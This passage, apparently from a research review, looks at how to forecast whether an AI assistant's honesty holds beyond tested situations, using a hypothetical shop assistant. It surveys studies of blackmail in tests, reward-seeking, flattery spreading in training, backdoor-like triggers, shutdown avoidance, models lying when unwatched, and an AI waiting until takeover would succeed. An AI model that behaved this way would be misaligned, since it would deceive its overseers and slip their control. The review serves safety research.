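Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, shows why relying on the blackmail test is risky. Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect. But the researchers also found that such training improved scores on the tests it resembled without improving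 results on a broader assessment. On a value-robustness curve, it would raise the points near the training data and might not change the distant ones.

Two assistants with equal honesty scores may warrant different forecasts if one learned from explanations and the other from examples of the test. But the training record alone wouldn't show how much more slowly the first assistant's robustness curve should fall. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack complete mechanistic explanations for several of their results, and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

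### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that would explain why reasons matter. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this theory, training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request, so researchers can predict a training example's effect by asking what sort of character that is.

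This explains emergent misalignment, and why it nearly disappears when the insecure code has an innocent purpose. In another case, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began giving the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

The theory also fits the cheese experiment. A preference for cream cheese over Brie could come from thrift or patriotism, and the documents determine which. Kutasov and colleagues found further support when they changed the AI's name in one of their tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under names other than Claude, as if some of its good behavior belonged to the character rather than to the whole network.

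The theory predicts that an assistant in situations far from its training will do what its character would do there. If it fails, the causes should be familiar ones such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. This helps testers, who can look for representations of these traits in the large body of human writing that the model learned from. But even a well-understood character is a limited guide to extreme cases. People can guess how an honest bookkeeper would handle a large refund, but they have much less idea how that bookkeeper would behave while running a thousand companies that no one could audit.

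#### Evidence that complicates the theory

Models make some mistakes that are hard to imagine any character making. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model correctly reasoned that the equation was true, answered that it was false, and then apologized and corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests.

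Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model's limited ability to portray its character. A novelist who is bad at chemistry may write a brilliant chemist who gets the boiling point of water wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any surprising behavior could count as a good character badly portrayed. A false report to a shop owner does the same damage whether the character is dishonest or badly portrayed. The theory would be more useful for extrapolating value-robustness curves if it specified in advance when the portrayal will fail.

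#### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behavior its persona accounts for. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant, so it might stop playing that role in an extreme situation. At the other, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, for example, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters has that goal.

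The experiments they describe give mixed evidence. Outside the usual chat format, assistants mostly continue text as they would have before post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. This counts against the idea that the network is always pursuing hidden goals.

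In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model it was built from showed no such preference. So the assistant's preferences affected text it was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think either result settles the question.

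They suspect the theory could become less accurate as developers do more post-training, particularly in roles unlike any in human writing, such as directly running hundreds of factories. They hadn't noticed it getting less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. But the shop owner would most need the theory to hold for an AI managing a thousand companies by methods no accountant can follow, and it is least certain there because that role is also unlike any human one.

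### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that the persona account is least likely to explain, because it rewards whatever works, whether or not a recognizable character would do it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. A wish to help customers and a wish to please the grader can both lead to such behavior.

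Researchers have begun to quantify such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several forms of reinforcement learning.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show the arithmetic of this kind of selection in a separate analysis. For a trait that can be read from a reply, such as flattery, they derive

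change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is the amount of the trait in a reply, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to gain probability. This formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

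Suppose 20% of the assistant's replies flatter the customer. The grader scores only accuracy, but the flattering replies happen to be more accurate, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.95. The covariance between flattery and this multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24% of replies.

Soubki and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small language model. They rewarded it only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, but each question included a hint from the user. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the trained models followed almost every incorrect hint in the tests. The equation closely matched this change.

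However, the equation needs the probabilities from after the training step, so it explains a change that has already happened. To forecast the next change, researchers would also need to know which traits will accompany high reward. Selection can't spread a trait that no reply shows yet. If the trait is a direction in the model's activity, that direction may change during training. The equation has a second term for this, but Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the layers that determined the measured activity.

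#### Why variety might favor pleasing the grader

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose there is enough computation for 1,000 training steps, spread evenly over 100 tasks, and each step makes a successful strategy 1% more likely relative to the alternatives. A habit that works on only one task is reinforced for ten steps and grows by a factor of 1.1. A strategy of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced for all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it could start out thousands of times rarer than the habit and still become more common.

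*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant.

This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, which recommends varied safety training. Kutasov and colleagues gave a model a wider range of instructions and tools in training, and its behavior in the misalignment tests improved faster. But honesty is also a strategy that works in many environments, if graders reward it in all of them. Varied training may well favor general strategies without determining which one. An honest assistant and one that seeks the grader's approval would both improve on tests where the grader rewards honesty, and would behave differently only where it doesn't. Developers can't assume that variety makes a curve safer to extrapolate unless they know which general strategy it strengthened.

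### Forecasting a successor

Suppose the shop owner plans to replace the assistant with a more capable model trained in a new way. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) states that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." A theory of training is supposed to make that prediction possible, since the developer knows how the successor will be trained before it exists.

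Brown and Young come closest to showing that this can work. They fitted their method only to agents trained on one goal, then used it to predict agents trained on two. Its error was about half that of random guessing (0.185 compared with 0.378), while a version that used only the latest goal had an error of 0.264. The theory therefore held after a real change in training, but the new agents had the same kind of network, were placed in the same mazes and chose among the same colors and shapes.

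The general form of the theory might apply to language models, but its numbers wouldn't. Crosses dominate the maze agents' preferences partly because networks of their type tend to learn shapes more easily than colors. The researchers would have to measure a new similarity table for any other kind of network. For a language model, they would first need a list of the features that make up its values, and nobody knows what belongs on that list or whether the features' effects are additive.

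Results from one family of language models may not transfer to another either. Højmark and colleagues found that a preference for the grader grew during the training of OpenAI's o3. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Perhaps Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking, or perhaps the method failed to change what the model believed. Either way, generalizing from o3 would have led to a wrong prediction about the measured result.

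Even with a full description of a model's training, much about its values may depend on chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small model choose its own rewards in 60 training runs. All the runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but they produced very different characters, including a party loyalist and one that claimed humanlike feelings. This was a toy project, and ordinary training constrains a model more tightly than self-chosen rewards do, though perhaps only in the situations it covers.

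Small differences at the start of reinforcement learning can also grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, focusing on how a model's state before this training affects what the training amplifies. A developer could therefore measure the successor's traits just before reinforcement learning and use the measurements to improve the forecast.

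At present, a theory of training can give good reasons not to extend a curve. If the successor's training will include examples that favor profit over honesty, or graders that can't detect a false account, the old assistant's scores are a poor guide, even if they form a smooth curve. To justify extending a curve, a theory would need a record of correct forecasts, made before the models were trained, for training changes about as large as the one the developer plans. Brown and Young's results don't provide such a record even for maze agents, because the researchers developed their method to explain preferences they had already observed. For language models, the developer could start to build one by training small successors with the new methods and predicting, before testing them, where each one's honesty will fail.

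## Testing what stays the same when conditions change

Any forecast about an untested situation assumes that some part of the system will work there as it did in the tests. For the shop assistant, this might be the link between an internal representation of honesty and what the assistant tells people. Researchers can't observe that link in the target situations, but they can test whether it holds under other changes.

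### Woodward's definition

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relation invariant if it would still hold as other conditions change. The changes under which it would hold make up its domain of invariance. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight on it, but only up to some weight.

An invariant relation must survive at least some interventions on its own variables, as well as changes in the background. An intervention changes one variable in a way that can affect the other only through the first. Woodward's example of a relation that fails this test is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. This would remain true if Mars were in a different position, but putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle to "low"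 by hand wouldn't cause one.

A probe may be a barometer of this kind, so testers have to change the internal activity directly as well as vary the situation.

### The condition for a value

Let A be the assistant's action, such as admitting or hiding a debt. V is the state of the internal variable that testers think carries the value, and F is the facts that ought to affect the action, such as whether a refund is due. E is the environment, meaning everything else about the situation, including the language, the other party and whether anyone reads the logs. The value is invariant across a set of environments if, for any two of them, e and e′,

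P(A | V = v, F = f, E = e) = P(A | V = v, F = f, E = e′).

P(A | …) is the probability of each action under the conditions after the bar, and the equation must hold for all values v and f that occur in both environments. A shorter way to write this is

A ⊥ E | (V, F),

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Someone who already knows V and F can't predict the action any better by learning the environment as well.

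The test uses only cases where a refund is due and V is strong. If the assistant is honest in 97% of them when the owner reads the logs and in 96% when nobody does, the results fit the condition. If the rates are 97% and 71%, being watched affects its honesty in some way that doesn't go through V.

The relationship between V and honesty can stay the same even as honesty scores fall. Suppose the assistant is always honest when V is strong and honest half the time when V is weak. The scores of 98%, 94%, 88% and 80% would then follow if V were strong in 96%, 88%, 76% and 60% of situations. Testers could forecast honesty at a new distance by measuring how often V is strong there, without grading any replies.

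Testers could fool themselves by reading V from the last layer, just before the assistant writes its reply, where V may simply be the assistant's decision about whether to lie. The condition would then hold almost everywhere, because every difference between environments would appear in how often the assistant decides to lie. Testers need a variable from earlier in the computation, and they need to know what makes it strong or weak.

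### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses invariance to find causes. The relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome's own mechanism. The method tests whether each set of possible predictors has the same relation to the outcome in all environments, then keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes.

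In this invented example, the outcome U is how far the assistant understates what the shop owes. One possible predictor is the temptation T, how much the shop would gain from a lie. The other is the strength of later complaints, C. All three are scores with an average of zero, and they follow

U = T + noise,  C = U + noise.

The noise in U always has a variance of 1. In refund emails, T and the noise in C also have variances of 1. In negotiations, both have variances of 4, because the sums vary more and suppliers complain less predictably. These are the best straight-line predictions of U:

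| Predictors | Refund emails | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2.00 | Error variance 5.00 |
| T | 1.00 × T, error variance 1.00 | 1.00 × T, error variance 1.00 |
| C | 0.67 × C, error variance 0.67 | 0.56 × C, error variance 2.22 |
| T and C | 0.50 × T + 0.50 × C, error variance 0.50 | 0.80 × T + 0.20 × C, error variance 0.80 |

In refund emails, complaints predict lies better than temptation does, so a tester who had only those emails would probably rely on complaints. But only the relation between temptation and lies is the same in both environments, so the method correctly identifies temptation as the cause. This matters at distance 8, where nobody understands the accounts well enough to complain, so a forecast based on complaints would predict honest reports.

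If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the method includes a false cause at most 5% of the time. Testers don't need to know what changed between the environments. But with only one environment, the empty set passes because there is nothing to compare, so the method can't identify any cause, no matter how much data there is.

A set passes when the test finds no significant difference, but a small sample can hide a real one. Peters and colleagues describe a gene whose activity clearly varied more after researchers disabled other genes. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant. That may be a real invariance, or there may be too little data to detect a change. If an assistant's honesty falls from 95% to 93% between two environments with 400 cases each, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so testers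 would usually miss it. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then check that the whole error bar lies within that limit.

### Learning invariant features

Nobody has a short list of candidate predictors for a language model's behavior. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to learn invariant features from raw data such as images. They imagined a network that learns to recognize cows from photographs taken mostly in green pastures and then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

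Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. The practical version minimizes

Σₑ [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ)²],

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and the slope is how quickly that error would change if all the outputs were scaled slightly up or down. A slope other than zero means that environment e would favor a different classifier. λ sets the size of the penalty for this.

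One of their tests uses colored handwritten digits, which the network must sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A network that relied only on color would average 85% in training and score 10% in the test. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that color is unreliable, and shuffling the two environments together removes it.

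Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that comparing training environments is often not enough to find the features whose relation to the label stays the same. Their model has some features with a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, whose relation to it varies between environments. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features, so 50 environmental features require at least 51 environments. With fewer environments, the method's best solution uses environmental features and has a lower training error than the right predictor. The situations a language model encounters probably differ in far more than 50 ways.

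The problem is worse when the data are nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, their formula implies that this predictor can match the ideal one on all but about four in a million training examples. In environments far enough from training, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on nearly every example. If the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong at least about 97% of the time. Ruling this out would require training environments that roughly cover the space of possible environments.

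The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would look nearly perfect, but it doesn't show that training would produce it. Training did produce a similar split in the small networks that labeled familiar strings of parentheses correctly and unfamiliar ones by their first symbol. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that several predictors can be truly invariant, and the one that does best in training may still do poorly elsewhere.

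### Properties that never vary

Testing can show that a property of the environment is harmless only if that property varies between tests. If every test lasts less than a day, for example, even a million tests can't distinguish "be honest" from "be honest on the first day".

Testers should therefore list what all their tests have in common. Perhaps the assistant never controlled more than $10,000, never dealt with copies of itself, and always worked on problems that a human could check. They can change the first two in simulations. They can't change the third, because they have to check the replies to grade them, but they can make a problem look impossible to check. For example, they could plant a known error in accounts that look too complicated for anyone to audit, and see whether the assistant reports it. This changes whether the assistant has reason to expect a check, but not how hard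 its work actually is to check.

### Deriving whether a result carries over

Some properties will stay fixed in every test, so the case for extending a curve has to include assumptions about them. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a way to state such assumptions and work out their consequences. They call a result transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new setting from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one.

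Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older. If each age group responds the same way in both cities, the doctors can reweight the results by age, just as the shop's testers could reweight the large-sum cases.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and the scores differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger, but not if the scores differ because New Yorkers are older. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from statistics alone whether the result needs adjusting.

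Pearl and Bareinboim express the missing knowledge in a selection diagram. Researchers draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, then add a square pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. By leaving out a square, they claim that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. If every variable has a square, nothing learned from the old experiments carries over.

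#### A diagram for the assistant

A simple diagram for the shop assistant has three variables. X is whether someone reads the logs, which the testers control. Z is whether the assistant expects to be caught if it lies, which the testers read from its internal activity. Y is whether its report is honest. Arrows run from X to Z, from Z to Y, and directly from X to Y.

At distance 8, someone may read the logs without understanding the accounts, so the assistant may not expect to be caught. A square therefore points to Z. If no square points to Y, and Z shares no hidden cause with X or Y, the result is transportable:

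P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), Z) × P\*(Z | X).

P is a probability in the tests, and P\* is a probability in the target situations. The term do(X) means that someone sets X rather than just observing it, and Σ sums over the possible values of Z.

Suppose that in the tests where someone reads the logs, the assistant expects to be caught in 95% of cases. It is honest in 99% of those cases and 60% of the others, or 97% overall. The testers then run it on simulated accounts that no human can grade, and find that it expects to be caught in only 20% of cases. Without any grading of the new reports, the formula predicts that honesty will fall from 97% to 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 60%, or about 68%.

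The forecast depends on the testers being right about which squares to leave out. A more capable assistant might find new ways to lie, which would require a square on Y. The formula would then fail, and the testers would have to measure honesty directly in the target situations.

A hidden cause of both Z and Y would also bias the calculation. For example, a reckless persona might make the assistant both less worried about being caught and more likely to lie. The few test cases in which it didn't expect to be caught would then mostly be ones where it had that persona. At distance 8 it would often be unworried just because the accounts are obscure, so the 68% forecast would be too pessimistic. Other hidden causes could make the forecast too optimistic.

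Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires knowing which mechanisms the two settings share. The method is therefore still subject to the extrapolator's circle Steel describes, but it shows what knowledge each forecast depends on.

### Why robust competence leaves the goal open

An agent that copes well with many changes must have learned something that stays true across them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise. It proves that if an agent's expected score stays close to the best possible score under a large enough set of changes to its environment, researchers can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. The model becomes exact as the agent's shortfall from the best possible score, called regret, falls to zero.

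The proof mixes changes with different probabilities and finds where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a treatment does good after one change to a hospital ward and harm after another. If the best decision switches from "don't treat" to "treat" when the chance of the first change reaches 25%, the benefit after that change must be three times the harm after the other. Enough of these switching points reveal how all the variables that influence the score affect one another.

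The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment on which its score depends. This is true of making a diagnosis but not of running a shop, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like the latter. The theorem also requires the agent to be robust to changes in every relevant variable. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is competent at only some goals, different models of the world can fit the same behavior.

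The result supports inferring real understanding from broad robustness, but only understanding of the environment. The theorem takes the agent's scoring rule as given. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find the best choices under any scoring rule that uses the same variables. An assistant that knows which false statements a customer would notice can use that knowledge to correct misunderstandings or to tell lies the customer won't notice.

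Some of the skills that make an agent robust could make its values look more stable than they are. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way for an agent to plan while estimating which shifted environment it is in. An assistant that does this well might also be better at recognizing tests.

### Tests that researchers can run now

Developers who can read and change a model's internal activity can already test parts of the invariance condition:

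| What the testers change | What they hold fixed | Result that supports extending the curve | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, role, length of conversation, or who reads the logs | V and the relevant facts | The honesty rate stays within the agreed limit | The rate moves outside the limit |
| V, by the same intervention in each environment | The relevant facts | Honesty changes by a similar amount everywhere | The effect disappears or reverses |
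| Whether a refund is due | V and the environment | The reply changes to match | The reply stays the same |

The testers should also leave out one environment at a time, fit the relation between V, F and A on the others, and use it to predict the results in the one they left out. Leaving out the most unusual environment is the hardest and most informative test.

Some existing results look unfavorable to this condition. The direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" had the opposite effect after the conversation about chakras. Whether the late checkpoint of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither experiment held a value variable fixed, so neither fully tests the condition. For instance, o3's beliefs about the grader might have changed V itself.

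A clear failure within the tested range is a strong reason not to use V to extend the curve. If the link between V and honesty changes between refund emails and negotiations, testers have no good reason to expect it to hold when the assistant runs a thousand companies. They can add another variable to their account and try again, but they need to test it in new environments because they chose it to explain failures they had already seen.

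The new variable may itself be a cause for concern. Suppose the relation becomes invariant once the testers include the assistant's expectation of being caught. They can now explain its honesty better, but they should also expect it to lie more wherever it thinks nobody can check its work.

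## The step from tested situations to superhuman ones

The shop assistant's curve ends at distance 4, a simulated month in charge of one shop. At distance 8, the assistant manages a thousand companies by methods no accountant can follow. At least four things change between these distances, and each weakens a different part of the evidence.

### What changes on the way to distance 8

An assistant that learns new abilities gains new options. For example, once it can forge an audit trail, it can back up a false report in a way it couldn't before. Any list of options that testers had made for one shop is then incomplete. Causal tests are still partly useful. Testers can simulate a new option and check whether the assistant's representation of honesty still affects what it does, but only for options they have imagined.

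Humans can also no longer judge the results, so testers can't score honesty or train new probes. They can still read the assistant's expectation of being caught but can't check that reading against known answers.

The mechanism may change. If developers retrain the assistant, they have to repeat the tests on the new weights, and until then only a theory of training supports the forecast. A system might also change without retraining. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by building on one another's ideas. An assistant that keeps notes and builds on its own conclusions for years might come to think in concepts it didn't have when the testers located its honesty. Tests that vary the length of a job help with this only up to the longest job they include.

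Finally, a single failure may be too many. A shop can survive a few dishonest refund emails, but a system that could seize control of a thousand companies has to refrain from doing so every time. No check described so far comes close to measuring a failure rate low enough to ensure that.

### Room for 300 failures

Suppose the assistant passes every one of n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

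e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. On a value-robustness curve, this result would be a point at 100% with an error bar down to 99.97%, which few readers would notice.

It takes 3 million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one expected failure in a million uses. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is still 63%. To bring that chance down to 5%, testers would have to run and grade about 58 million tests without a failure.

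These figures assume that the model will be used in situations like the tested ones. If it isn't, a failure that was rare in testing can become common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model could pass any number of tests set before then and still fail every time afterward. Hilton thinks that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases than only sampling its outputs.

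### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

A model that answers a query safely once might still answer it harmfully in one attempt out of 10,000. Testers can learn more by estimating how likely the query is to produce a bad output on each attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this likelihood for each query and called it the elicitation probability.

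They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores should often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend the line. If the line holds, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

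| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.15 | 32% |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that produces a bad output about a third of the time.

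Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers a false sense of security. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

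In another experiment, closer to values, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast how often a prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using samples in which no prompt had. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written answers may not match what it does with real tools.

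The method extrapolates to more queries, not to greater distances. Jones and colleagues forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, but they assume that the later queries come from the same population, and they didn't study distribution shift. Testers could use the method to estimate the worst result in a million simulated months at distance 4, but not to extrapolate from there to distance 8. The method can also miss a rare trigger within the same population. If one customer in 100,000 uses a phrase that makes the assistant lie, the ten worst queries in an ordinary sample of 1,000 are unlikely to give any hint of it.

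Answering each query many times is also expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the cost by steering a model toward the harmful behavior and then correcting for the steering:

estimated rate = average of [H × P(output under the original model)/P(output under the steered model)],

where H is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. Suppose the steered assistant lies in half of its replies, and each of those lies is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000, and a few hundred samples may be enough to find it. The weakness is that steering toward one kind of lie may never produce the others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a different rare-event method, whose estimates could also serve as inputs to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

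### Estimating failures from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano leads, want to estimate rare failures without first observing one in a sample. They try to calculate a network's behavior from its weights, a method they call mechanistic estimation.

Mike Winer illustrates the principle with a number puzzle in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. The usual estimate is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

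A mechanistic estimator is built on a reason to expect an average near zero, and it treats different numbers as unrelated. It therefore doesn't generalize from the 100 results to other numbers, so its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002, which is much closer to the truth. Anyone who extends a curve from its shape alone relies on the assumption behind the first estimate. But the mechanistic estimate can also be very wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. Winer responds that such a failure must have a structural reason, which researchers could find and add to the estimator.

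A similar calculation works for rare events in a very simple network. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve, it will be more than six standard deviations above average about once in a billion tries. Someone who sampled 10,000 inputs would almost certainly not see this happen, but could still calculate its probability from the formula for the bell curve.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole networks, using multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest types, with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates the distribution of activity that each layer passes to the next. It describes these distributions with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and the rest measure how far the distribution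 departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a more accurate estimate.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling on that budget does worse than always guessing zero. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

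None of these networks had been trained. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve, and they call trained networks a key challenge. Training adds structure to the weights, and an estimator that treats them as random will miss it. Winer adds that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behavior. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them after training would reveal nothing more than the network's behavior does. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

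That part of the program is still at an early stage. Winer wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind and had spent very little time on realistic input data. ARC has started a public contest to improve its estimators, but the contest is for random networks.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano described the program as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior was, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. He thinks that if the program is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

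A mechanistic explanation could be very useful because it could predict failures that no one has seen. If researchers knew that a model gave true answers only because it classified its situation as training, they could predict what would happen once it stopped classifying it that way. Christiano notes that nobody can currently use the mechanism of a model like GPT-5.6 to predict even how often it will solve simple math problems.

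Even a perfect estimator would need a description of the target situations and a definition of failure precise enough to use in a calculation, and a network's weights contain neither. Winer calls this definition the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. "Moves money without permission" could probably be defined that precisely, but "gives a misleading account of a business that no human understands" would be much harder to define.

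### Whether anyone can learn enough beforehand

Carlsmith gives the most hopeful detailed account of how developers might cross this gap. He separates safe inputs, where a system would have no real chance of causing a catastrophe even if it tried, from dangerous inputs, where it would. Developers would get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it wasn't faking good behavior there. They would then study how its behavior generalizes from one kind of safe input to another until they could justifiably predict what it would do on dangerous ones. They would also have to give it instructions that rule out the catastrophic options.

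The plan's strength is the order of its steps, because once a system isn't trying to mislead its testers, the rest is a difficult but ordinary scientific problem. Researchers can set up many safe transitions that resemble the dangerous one, and AI systems could do much of the work, so a science of AI behavior could run far more experiments than human psychology ever has. Carlsmith doesn't claim that anyone has completed these steps, and he expects all but the last to be very hard.

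Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also argues that the requirements for safe AI motivations are lower than people often assume. An AI system whose long-term goals would shape the whole future might need nearly perfect values, but one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power needs much less, and its reasons for refusing don't have to resemble human ones. He notes that image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though they make some mistakes that no person would make. If he is right, the vertical axis of a value-robustness curve could measure whether a system tried to seize control, which is easier to judge than whether it was honest in every respect. But Carlsmith concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that a system might find a harmful course of action that its refusals don't cover. He also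 thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before an AI system could kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and the time after, when it could do so and must never try. They compare the change to launching a rocket, because engineers can run many tests on the ground but can fix little after liftoff.

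Earlier tests could still be informative if this argument is correct. But an AI system that is deciding whether to take control has a reason to consider whether it would succeed. It would fail in every safe test and succeed after the change. Testers can try to convince a system that it would succeed, but a more capable system is better at noticing the pretense. No safe, honest test can therefore vary the property that matters most, which is whether the system would succeed.

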